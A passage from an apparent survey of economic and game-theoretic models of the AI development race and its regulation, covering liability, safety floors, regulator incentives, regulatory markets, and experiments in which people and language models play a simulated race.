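Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that Tan's remedies need an authority with power over every participant, which does not exist internationally. Kapelko proposes a voluntary intermediary that arranges for AI laboratories to share computing power and data. It would charge them for the extra danger this sharing creates and spend the money on safety research. The sharing brings deployment closer, so the plan works only if the research makes AI safer faster than the sharing makes it more capable. Some safety research also improves capabilities, and Kapelko shows that if too much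 of the money goes to such research, arranging more deals cannot make the plan work.

### How many companies should race?

A regulator might find it easier to influence the number of competitors than the size of the prize. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe. In their model, an industry split among more firms puts more of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

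They also find a critical market size. A firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain if the market is smaller than this and to lose if it is larger, yet firms keep racing even then. As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm 50. With few firms and a 20% risk, the winner expects to gain 70. With many firms and a 70% risk, the winner expects to lose 5, but a firm that leaves the race to the others expects to lose 35, so it would still rather win. Dziuda gives the same reason in a UChicago Harris article (2026), saying that firms race "because other firms are racing".

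Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on risk reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then pursue both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase risk in a concentrated industry. The researchers suggest having fewer competitors and giving each one more support. They also see merit in a cautious public AI project that leads private firms to slow down.

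The model may also explain why AI companies call for regulation while they race. A company that prefers a slower race can't slow it alone, but a rule that applies to every company relieves the pressure to race. This does not prove that any particular company is sincere, since a rule that reduces the number of competitors would also benefit those that remain.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, analyzes such a race using illustrative numbers. Three companies decide how much computing power to use to build stronger models. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake. Slower progress gives safety research more time to work, but it also prolongs the period in which dangerous systems are in use.

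An extra month of delay is worthwhile to a company only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole race, by enough. If one rule slowed all three companies equally, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to make up for the later reward. A company deciding alone needs a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much, partly because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, but mostly because a month's delay makes it less likely to win.

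| | Length of the race in months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 | 81% |
| Common rule for three, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule for three, with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

The figures for three racing companies are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose that speed. The model's contribution is the comparison with the other rows. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. But Gan readjusts the strength of competition here to keep the racing speed the same, so the comparison cannot show whether greater danger would slow the companies down.

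A single company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the pace of the 69-month race, the others reduce the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Higher safety spending without a speed limit also achieves less than the rule. If every company raises it from 5% to 25% of computing power, racing companies respond by spending more on research too, and the probability is still 54%. This is the basis for the paper's criticism of the White House accord, which provides for audits but lets every company choose its speed.

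The companies would also slow down if each immediately published everything it learned about building stronger models, because none could then get ahead. In practice, publication would be delayed and would also reach foreign rivals. The common rule in the table is based only on the companies' joint interest, not on losses to everyone else, so the public might want an even slower race than that rule allows.

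### When greater danger does restrain developers

Tan's model and the race model seem to disagree partly because "greater danger" can mean either a larger catastrophe or a more likely one. In Tan's condition, G > I/q, a larger catastrophe doesn't change the threshold, but a more likely one raises it, because a system that fails earns no prize. With I = 8, the threshold rises from 10 to 40 if q falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Likewise, in the race model, a high p_r makes developers careful, but a larger E does not. Both models therefore suggest that developers will worry much more about a product that probably won't work than about one that probably will but could do enormous damage.

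The cancellation effect also depends on what happens if a country waits. Tan assumes that the rival will then deploy an equally dangerous system. Suppose instead that the rival does so only with probability x, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both countries get 0. Deploying first is then worthwhile when

G > [I + (1 − x)(1 − q)D]/q

With the same numbers as before, the thresholds are as follows.

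| Chance that the rival deploys anyway, x | Threshold at D = 100 | Threshold at D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 35 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 135 |
| 0% | 35 | 260 |

Even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. This simple calculation ignores the option of deploying later, which would make waiting even more attractive. Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence relies on the same reasoning. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes it less willing to attack, but refraining from deploying AGI does not protect a country if its rival is certain to deploy.

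Whether x is close to 100% is partly a matter of belief. Tan contrasts the result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Countries in the RAND model choose before the race begins, when each can still expect the other to hold back, whereas those in Tan's model are already racing.

Firms in a race can also show restraint if they can react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both firms also share the loss from a disaster, a firm can pause and rely partly on its rival's own wish to avoid one. The firm that is behind keeps earning money as long as no disaster happens. Because waiting preserves something of value, the firms will not race forever if the danger is high enough.

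Armstrong's teams have another reason to be careful. As in Tan's model, a disaster is equally bad for the winner and the loser, so it does not affect who should win, but it does affect how safe the teams should be because each sets the risk of its own system. At the moment of deployment, Tan's countries can only launch a system of a given quality or let the other side launch one.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can produce too much caution as well as too little. In their model, two firms decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. An early release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can still withdraw it. The first firm to release gains a larger share of the market, but a firm whose system does harm must pay for part of the damage. A firm that waits avoids that payment, so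 the loss does not cancel out when the firm compares releasing with waiting.

As the probability that a system is unsafe rises, the firms first go through a stage of releasing too early, because each wants to be ahead. At higher risk, each may wait for the other to release first, although they would earn more in total if both released. At still higher risk, neither releases early, and competition no longer changes the outcome. Premature release is more likely when the two systems share the same flaws. A firm whose own system is safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too, which makes a head start more valuable.

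Choi and colleagues also conclude that a firm should pay for a share of the harm equal to its share of the benefits. If a safe system brings the firm 10 in profit and consumers another 20, the firm gets a third of the benefits, so it should pay 30 if an unsafe system does 90 in harm. With that liability, a single firm would release its system at the best time for society. Two competing firms might still release too early, because liability doesn't reduce the advantage of being first. For that case, Choi and colleagues consider direct regulation based on risk assessment.

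## Do weak rules or unreliable regulators undo the benefit?

A safety rule aimed at a real danger can still fail if a company responds by leaving the safety work to someone else, or if the regulator finds that enforcement costs more than it brings in. In models of these problems, a weak rule can make a product less safe than no rule would, and heavy fines achieve nothing if regulators have no reason to look for offenders.

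### How a weak safety floor can backfire

For many AI products, one company (the developer) builds a general-purpose system and another (the adapter) turns it into a product for a particular use, such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a game-theoretic model to examine which of the two should have to meet a safety floor, a minimum level of safety with penalties strict enough that nobody sells below it.

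1. The regulator announces a floor for the developer, the adapter or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the system and brings its safety up to some level.
4. The adapter can raise the safety further.
5. The product earns revenue, which the companies split as agreed.

Either company can also walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety of 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or about 0.19.

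Suppose the regulator requires adapters to reach a safety level of 0.40, which is below the product's current 0.50. The developer can now gain by investing nothing, because the adapter will bring the product up to 0.40 by itself in order to sell it. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Without the requirement, the developer would have been worse off investing nothing, because the adapter would have added only its usual 0.25 and the developer would have earned 0.125.

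The table shows what happens under different floors with an equal split.

| Floor on developer | Floor on adapter | Safety after developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

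In this example, any floor on adapters alone between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. Below that range, the developer doesn't cut its investment because it would lose too much revenue. Above it, the floor makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, a floor slightly below the unregulated level of safety will backfire. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer gets a larger share of the revenue.

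But the damage may be small. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. Companies may also change how they split revenue once they know the rule. If they chose the split that maximised their joint profit under the floor of 0.40, the developer would get slightly less than 40% of the revenue and would no longer gain by cutting its investment, so safety would stay at 0.50. Only floors between about 0.44 and 0.50 would still lower safety.

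### Why a floor on both companies works better

A floor on the developer limits how much work it can leave to the adapter. The third row of the table shows that this floor can be very low and still work. A developer that cut its investment to 0.12 would earn slightly less than if it kept its investment unchanged, so it does not cut. A floor of 0.10 would be too low to prevent this.

Higher floors on both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer, as in the last row. The companies don't reach this outcome without the rule because the adapter moves last. If the developer voluntarily invested 0.50, the adapter would stop at 0.75 instead of 1, and the developer would earn only 0.125. With the rule, each company knows the other will meet its floor, so companies have a reason to ask for regulation even if they are not racing anyone.

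A floor of 1 on adapters alone also produces a safety level of 1, but it leaves the adapter with no profit. Any further cost would drive the adapter out of the market, and the product would disappear.

Laufer and colleagues find similar results when companies invest in performance as well as safety. In an example with one developer and three adapters in different fields, a safety floor for the adapters alone made two of the three products less safe. A floor for the developer alone made all three slightly safer. Adding the adapter floor to the developer floor made the least safe product safer and kept the others at least as safe as they would have been with no rules.

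The model has no probability of disaster, so it can't show directly how the best floor varies with technology risk. In the model, a floor's effect depends on how much customers will pay for safety. If they fear accidents more and pay twice as much for each unit of safety, the unregulated product's safety rises from 0.50 to 1, and a floor on adapters alone lowers safety if it is set between 0.75 and 1. A floor of 0.80 falls in that range, although it would have raised safety when customers cared less. A regulator therefore needs to know how safe the product would be without the rule. Harm to outsiders doesn't affect revenue, so it doesn't change which floors lower safety. It only makes a badly chosen floor more harmful.

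### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring in a similar supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model because it saves them money.

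Tsoy attributes the different result to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. The order of play is probably an important part of the difference. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies fix the split before the developer invests, so a developer that does less keeps its share. In Tsoy's game, the provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so customers pay less for a model that leaves them with more safety work.

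Each firm in Tsoy's model tops up the provider's safety training until it reaches a target:

target = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

b is the size of the accident costs that safety training can reduce, A is how strongly a firm's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of a unit of training, and β is how quickly training reduces accidents. If β, A and λ are all 1 and b is 100, the target is 10 units.

Suppose there are ten firms and the provider can collect half of what its safety work saves them. Its training data is less relevant to each firm's business, so it has to buy 6.25 units of data to provide 2.5 useful ones, or 25 to provide 5. If data costs 1 per unit, the provider stops at 2.5 useful units. Providing 5 would cost it another 18.75 and save the ten firms 25, but it would collect only 12.5 of that. Each firm still reaches its target by adding the missing 7.5 units itself, but the market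 therefore makes safety more expensive than necessary.

Tsoy's formulas give these results for different policies.

| Policy | Provider supplies | Each firm adds | Total safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Floor of 8 on firms' products | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Floor of 12 on firms' products | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Floor of 5 on the provider's model | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Subsidy for half of the provider's safety costs | 5 | 5 | 10 |
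| Subsidy for half of the firms' safety costs | 1.3 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| Fines that double the firms' accident costs | 2.5 | 11.6 | 14.1 |

A weak safety floor on the firms has no effect in this model, though it could do harm in Laufer and colleagues' model. A moderate floor on the provider saves the industry money but doesn't make the products safer, because the firms cut their own safety effort by the same amount. Subsidising the provider doesn't make the products safer either, as long as the firms are still adding some safety effort of their own. If the provider already supplies so much that the firms add none, subsidising the provider raises safety but subsidising the firms doesn't.

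Fines and strict floors reduce profits, so firms may decide not to use the model or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies avoid this but cost public money. Competition leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but it also leaves each firm with less profit to protect.

Tsoy also finds that moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider only raises the access fee to cover it. Who was liable mattered in the earlier model of hallucinations because customers couldn't see how much the developer had invested. Tsoy's firms know how safe the model is when they negotiate the fee. If they didn't, the provider couldn't charge for safety, and the market's main incentive for safety would disappear.

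Firms invest more when accidents cost them more, but not enough to cancel the added danger. If b rises from 100 to 400 in the example, the target doubles to 20 units, but each firm's expected accident costs also double, from 10 to 20. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only less serious failures, such as toxic output, that become predictably rarer with more training. A catastrophe that falls mostly on outsiders, or that would bankrupt the firm anyway, adds little to b. Customers may therefore insist on a chatbot that doesn't embarrass them but demand little protection against a disaster.

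### Regulators who would rather not enforce

Both supply-chain models assume perfect enforcement. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, instead treat regulators as a third population with interests of their own, alongside users and developers. A private audit firm working for the government, for example, might cut corners to save money without taking a single bribe. Members of each population imitate those who earn more, as in the race model. (The next section covers language models that play this kind of game.)

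Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. A user gains b_U from a safe system and ε × b_U from an unsafe one. The more dangerous the system, the lower ε is, and when ε is negative, an unsafe system leaves its user worse off than no system. Making a system safe costs the developer an extra c_P. A regulator receives funding b_R only if users adopt the system. Enforcing the rules costs the regulator c_R, and punishing a developer costs the regulator a further v and the developer u.

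Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who are safe, and z the share of regulators who enforce.

| Choice | Pays when |
|---|---|
| A user trusts the system | y + ε(1 − y) > 0 |
| A developer makes it safe | u·x·z > c_P |
| A regulator enforces | −c_R − x(1 − y)v > 0 |

The last condition can never hold, because enforcement adds costs and brings regulators nothing in return. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers stop investing in safety. A larger fine u doesn't help, because the developer's condition multiplies it by z, which falls to zero. Users' response depends on the risk. They keep using unsafe systems if ε is positive, because these are still better than nothing, and stop using AI if ε is negative.

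The government could pay regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they catch. With a reward of R, regulators gain from enforcement when x(1 − y)(R − v) exceeds c_R. Suppose all users trust the system, c_R and v are both 1, and R is 6. Regulators then gain from enforcement only while more than 20% of developers are unsafe. When fewer are unsafe, regulators enforce less and unsafe development returns, so the populations oscillate around a point where 80% of developers are safe.

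Users will accept those odds only if ε is above −4, which means an unsafe system harms its user less than four times as much as a safe one helps. If the harm is greater, users leave and the rewards disappear. Alalawi and colleagues likewise find that rewards lead to some safe development and some trust, as long as the system is not too risky for users.

### Users who look at the regulator's record

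Alalawi and colleagues' other solution is conditional trust. Users look at the regulator's past performance and adopt the system only if that record is good. A regulator that doesn't enforce then loses its funding. If all developers are safe, enforcement pays when

b_R·x > c_R

Here x is the share of users who trust conditionally, while the others never adopt. If funding is 4 and enforcement costs 1, the regulator gains from enforcing once more than a quarter of users trust conditionally. Unlike a reward for catching offenders, this incentive remains when there are no offenders left to punish. It fails if enforcement costs more than the funding that depends on enforcement.

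Conditional trust can also support safe development of a very dangerous system, because users face no danger once all developers are safe. But that outcome is harder to reach, because users need more developers to be safe before they benefit from adopting. By the user's condition in the table, more than half of developers must be safe when ε is −1, and more than 90% when it is −9. A dangerous technology may therefore remain stuck with few users, no enforcement and no investment in safety, even though a better outcome would be stable once reached.

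This mechanism protects only users. Someone who uses an AI system to produce disinformation or plan a cyber-attack may be satisfied with it. For such harm, ε can be close to 1 however much damage the system does to others, and users have no reason to punish a lax regulator.

It also requires users to keep paying attention. When every regulator is reliable, checking the record doesn't change a user's choice, so any effort spent on it is wasted and users may stop. In the example above, a regulator could safely neglect its work once more than three quarters of users trusted the system unconditionally.

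*Trust or Check?* (2026) examines this problem in a repeated game between users and AI developers, in which trusting means monitoring less often. It concludes that users should never trust completely, because developers could then shift growing risks onto them. It also finds that low monitoring costs are important for safe development. As an illustration, a check that costs 0.5 and would prevent harm of 10 is worth making when the chance of harm is above 5%. If the harm is 100 instead, or the check costs 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Users should therefore check more dangerous systems more often, but only if they know that the systems are dangerous.

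### Journalists as investigators

Many people may hear about a scandal involving a regulator, though few will read its inspection reports. To extend the conditions above to include the media, suppose all developers are safe, all users trust conditionally, and journalists expose a negligent regulator with probability m. A regulator then expects to lose m × b_R of its funding by being negligent, so it does better by enforcing the rules when m × b_R is greater than the cost of enforcement, c_R. With funding of 4 and a cost of 1, journalists have to expose more than a quarter of negligent regulators.

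Journalists can also investigate developers directly, which could work even where no regulator exists. If an unsafe developer loses sales worth 5 when exposed, and safety costs 1, developers choose safety once journalists would expose more than a fifth of unsafe products.

But investigations cost newspapers money. If an investigation costs 1 and a scandal is worth 10 to a newspaper, investigating at random is worthwhile only when more than 10% of investigations find a scandal. The press would therefore lose interest as conduct improved, much like a regulator who earns a reward for each offender caught. A more dangerous technology makes for bigger stories, and if a scandal were worth 50, investigations would be worthwhile until misconduct fell to 2%. But this applies only to dangers that journalists can recognise and readers care about. Journalists may not recognise a hidden flaw in a system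 that has never harmed anyone, and readers may not care about it.

### Private regulators who compete for business

Under the regulatory markets that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019, the government would set safety targets and license private companies to carry out inspections. Every AI company would have to hire one of these private regulators to show that it meets the targets. Competition is supposed to encourage the regulators to find better ways of testing AI systems.

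*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds such regulators to the short AI race described earlier. A regulator can invest in good tests, which have a 60% chance of detecting unsafe development in the main example, or save the money and detect nothing. AI companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide whether to work safely. A company that the regulator catches has to slow to half the speed of a safe one.

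The government can't directly observe how good a regulator is, so the results depend on what it pays regulators for. A bounty rewards a regulator for catching unsafe companies. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers unsafe conduct that the regulator missed. The table gives a regulator's profit when good tests cost 1 and the payment is 1.2.

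| How the AI companies behave | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, no tests | Vigilant payment, good tests | Vigilant payment, no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The third row matters most because it describes companies that respond to the threat of detection. Under a bounty, good tests deter these companies from unsafe work, so the regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty. The regulator therefore does better without tests, and the companies go back to unsafe work. A bigger bounty wouldn't help, since there would still be nobody to catch. Bova and colleagues find that bounties have almost no effect on safety in the long run. They add that a bounty could tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations.

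A vigilant payment rewards regulators for deterring unsafe work, so in the third row they gain from good tests as long as the payment exceeds the cost of testing. But if companies become safe out of habit, as in the first row, a regulator earns more by dropping its tests, and unsafe work can return. As a result, some regulators in the dilemma zone have poor tests at any given time.

### How good should the tests be?

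Better tests lower the level of risk at which companies choose safety. The calculation behind the following thresholds uses Bova and colleagues' payoffs, with unsafe work 1.5 times as fast as safe work. It ignores the small cost of safety measures and assumes that two unsafe companies win nothing if the regulator catches both.

| Probability of detection | Companies choose safety when p_r is above |
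|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0 (at every level of risk) |

Companies are better off as a group working safely when p_r is above 0.33, so a detection rate of about 60% nearly removes the dilemma zone. At 80%, companies work safely even where they would gain as a group from taking risks. With a lower detection rate, penalties must be harsher to have the same effect.

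Bova and colleagues also compare the regulatory market with a government agency that always tests at the same 60% rate. The agency does better in the dilemma zone because it never neglects its tests, but worse at low risk, where companies work unsafely despite the tests and the agency keeps slowing them down. At p_r = 0.1, the slowdown reduces the average winnings of two unsafe companies from 0.675 to 0.43, in the units used earlier for the race. Private regulators stop testing in that situation because they can neither deter the companies nor reliably catch both, as the second row of the payment table shows. Bova and colleagues regard this as a useful safeguard against over-regulation when nobody knows the true risk.

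The safeguard is useful only if the companies bear most of the harm. If a disaster would do the public harm worth nine times the prize, a risk of 0.1 is high enough to justify restraint, yet private regulators would still stop testing. Bova and colleagues accept that over-regulation becomes a minor concern when harm to outsiders is large, and in that case they favour larger payments and higher detection rates. With the numbers above, a payment above about 2.8 would keep regulators testing even when companies are always unsafe.

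Vigilant payments also require the government to find what private regulators have missed. If the government discovers only half of those failures, a negligent regulator keeps half of its payments on average, and the minimum payment that makes good tests worthwhile doubles from 1 to 2. A government that lacks the expertise to inspect AI systems therefore can't simply buy it from a market. Bova and colleagues consider government expertise and a private market complementary, and suggest that private regulators could also enforce the voluntary safety pledges discussed earlier.

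AI companies would probably pay more for a regulator that they expect to judge them favourably. Bova and colleagues mention the credit rating agencies that overlooked new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–8. The same concern applies to the outside evaluators in the White House accord, who have little reason to look hard for dangers if they lose nothing by missing one and might lose a client by reporting one.

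## Do people, language models and AI companies behave as the models predict?

The results so far follow from assumptions about what developers earn and how they adapt. Researchers have begun to test some of these assumptions by having people and language models play the AI race. People responded to the level of risk much less sharply than the race model predicts. The language models behaved very differently from one another, and small changes in wording could alter their choices. AI companies also provided evidence in 2026, when some slowed down, promised restraint or withdrew an earlier promise.

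### Paid volunteers in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, which depended partly on the race. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round, both chose between a safe step of length 1 and an unsafe step of length 1.5. They also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points per round, as in the original race model. From round five on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race was expected to last nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

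A winner that had taken unsafe steps might then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. If all its steps had been unsafe, the probability of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If half had been unsafe, the probability was half as large. Losers kept their round earnings no matter how many unsafe steps they had taken.

Each of the three groups falls into a different zone of the race model. Two players who always play safe expect to earn 59 points each, and two who always play unsafe expect 68 each before accounting for setbacks, so the pair does better by playing safe when the maximum risk exceeds 13%. With these payoffs, always playing safe risk-dominates always playing unsafe above 66%. Both thresholds are lower than in the short race (33% and 78%) because this race lasts the same number of rounds at either speed, so an unsafe pair doesn't get its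 prize any sooner.

The predictions below come from an evolutionary version of the experiment with strong imitation. This version includes players who copy their rival's last move, and *Humans Are More Diverse* gives the exact figures for it.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Points for each of two always-safe players | Points for each of two always-unsafe players | Predicted unsafe choices | Unsafe choices by people |
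|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model predicts a collapse in unsafe play between 60% and 90%, but people behaved almost identically in those two groups. This was the comparison that the researchers had planned in advance. They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not play as expected. Unsafe play was somewhat more common there, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up about two thirds of the 10% group and less than a quarter of the 60% group. The difference just reaches statistical significance in a simple comparison, but not once the researchers control for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk. (One caption in the paper gives the direction of the difference the wrong way round, contradicting its summary table.)

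This result counts against the predicted threshold but does not conclusively refute it, because the evolutionary model describes a population that races many times and copies whoever does well, whereas each participant raced only once. Companies racing for a decisive prize may also get only one attempt, so the experiment could resemble their situation more closely than the model does.

Some unsafe play makes sense even at 90%. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival is always safe. A player who takes one unsafe step wins by half a step, with a 10% risk of a setback, and expects 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. The advantage shrinks with every further unsafe step. A player who takes five unsafe steps out of nine, close to the average share that people chose, expects 58 points. Most participants in the 90% group therefore took more risk than this reasoning supports.

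The evolutionary model fit the data better when the researchers added a lot of randomness. In the original version, a player who sees someone else earn 50 points more is practically certain to copy them. In the best-fitting version, the probability is about 62%. That much randomness moves all the predictions towards the middle, where people's choices were anyway, so the better fit is only weak evidence that the rest of the model is right.

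### The rival's last move matters more than the risk

People reacted more clearly to each other. If the rival had just taken an unsafe step, a player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round more than doubled. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, the probability of an unsafe choice would rise from 50% to about 70%. This pattern resembles the conditionally safe strategy in the race model, which copies the rival's last move.

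However, the researchers looked for this effect only after their planned comparisons had found nothing. In another analysis, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the corresponding effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. Part of the apparent reaction may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. But players who had just made an unsafe choice were slightly more likely to make another if they were ahead. Across all situations combined, position had no clear effect.

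The rules of the experiment also give a trailing player a reason to take risks. Only winners can suffer a setback, so unsafe steps can't hurt a trailing player unless it catches up. In the original race model, a disaster can hit an unsafe developer whether or not it is ahead. A real company could likewise cause an accident without ever taking the lead.

Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six lotteries, did not predict how they played. The researchers conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, for example through monitoring, transparency and credible commitments. This is plausible, but the experiment tested none of these measures. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would play without one. It also included no regulator and no harm to anyone outside the race.

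### Language models in the same race

Language models are much cheaper than volunteers, and researchers can run thousands of races with them. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares people with several commercial models, each playing against a copy of itself. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for the five models that have published figures at every risk level. Each figure is based on only 20 players.

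| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

None of the five language models showed the predicted collapse between 60% and 90%. The three Gemini models gradually became safer as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly responded to it.

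Claude Opus 5 behaved more like a player with a threshold, almost always choosing unsafe development at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate of unsafe play, 33%, suggests that it was mostly safe at 60% too, where the evolutionary model predicts nearly universal unsafe play. Mutual safety is the better outcome for the pair at 60% risk, and it is also an equilibrium if players have to choose one kind of development for the whole race. But mutual safety is easier to reach for a model playing against its own copy, which is likely to reason as it does, than for a company that can't be sure its competitors will.

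The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. In the race model, more competitors make safety harder. GPT-5 nano's choices were unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time as the group grew, and GPT-5.4 nano's were unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily. This is a weak test because changing the group size also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

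### How wording changes the result

One model, the small open Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did play safe at all three levels of risk when the researchers presented the game as a technology race. They also told the game through seven other stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. In some of those stories, up to about a third of Qwen's choices were unsafe. With the standard wording, the unsafe share was 52%.

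Qwen had not understood the game, so the safe result is not evidence of caution. In a separate test, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. It also did badly on a comprehension test for the versions with stories.

The effect of the story also depended on which letter stood for safe development. The choice of story changed Qwen's behaviour by up to 34 percentage points when the letter was P, but made no difference when it was Q. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so a player who understood them would have had no reason to behave differently. When the researchers gave Qwen the correct arithmetic for the current round, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, although the margins of error overlap.

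More capable models also followed cues in their instructions. The researchers described the company's executive in six ways, from very risk-averse to very willing to take risks. Moving from the first description to the last raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

Anyone who uses language models to simulate developers can therefore get almost any rate of unsafe development by choosing the model and the prompt. Running more races would reduce random error but would not solve this problem. For example, a simulation of a new liability rule might show developers becoming safer merely because the instructions now contain the word "liability". To rule that out, researchers would have to check that the model can calculate the payoffs, repeat the test with different wording and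 other models, and compare the results with how people behave.

Matching people's average behaviour would not be enough for a language model to stand in for them. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5.4 nano was unsafe 54% of the time and people 56%, but the rival's last move was much more useful for predicting people's choices than for predicting GPT-5.4 nano's. People also varied much more. The researchers found eleven common patterns of play, although about one player in eight fitted none of them. All eleven patterns occurred among people, while 95% of the players run by GPT-5 nano fell into three. Imitation in the evolutionary models depends on such variety, which a simulated industry made up of copies of one model would lack.

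### Language models as regulators, developers and users

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play the game between users, developers and regulators that Alalawi and colleagues had analysed mathematically. In each game, three copies of one model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played the three roles. The researchers varied the cost of enforcement, the danger to users and the reward for catching unsafe developers.

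The most useful comparison concerns conditional trust, where users look at the regulator's record. In the mathematical model, conditional trust can sustain enforcement only if the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement. Funding was 4 throughout, so enforcement is possible in the model at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5.

| Cost of enforcement | Theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
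| 0.5 | Trust, safety and enforcement can last | Mostly trust, safety and enforcement | Mostly no trust, unsafe development and no enforcement |
| 5 | They break down | Mostly trust, safety and enforcement | Mostly no trust, unsafe development and no enforcement |

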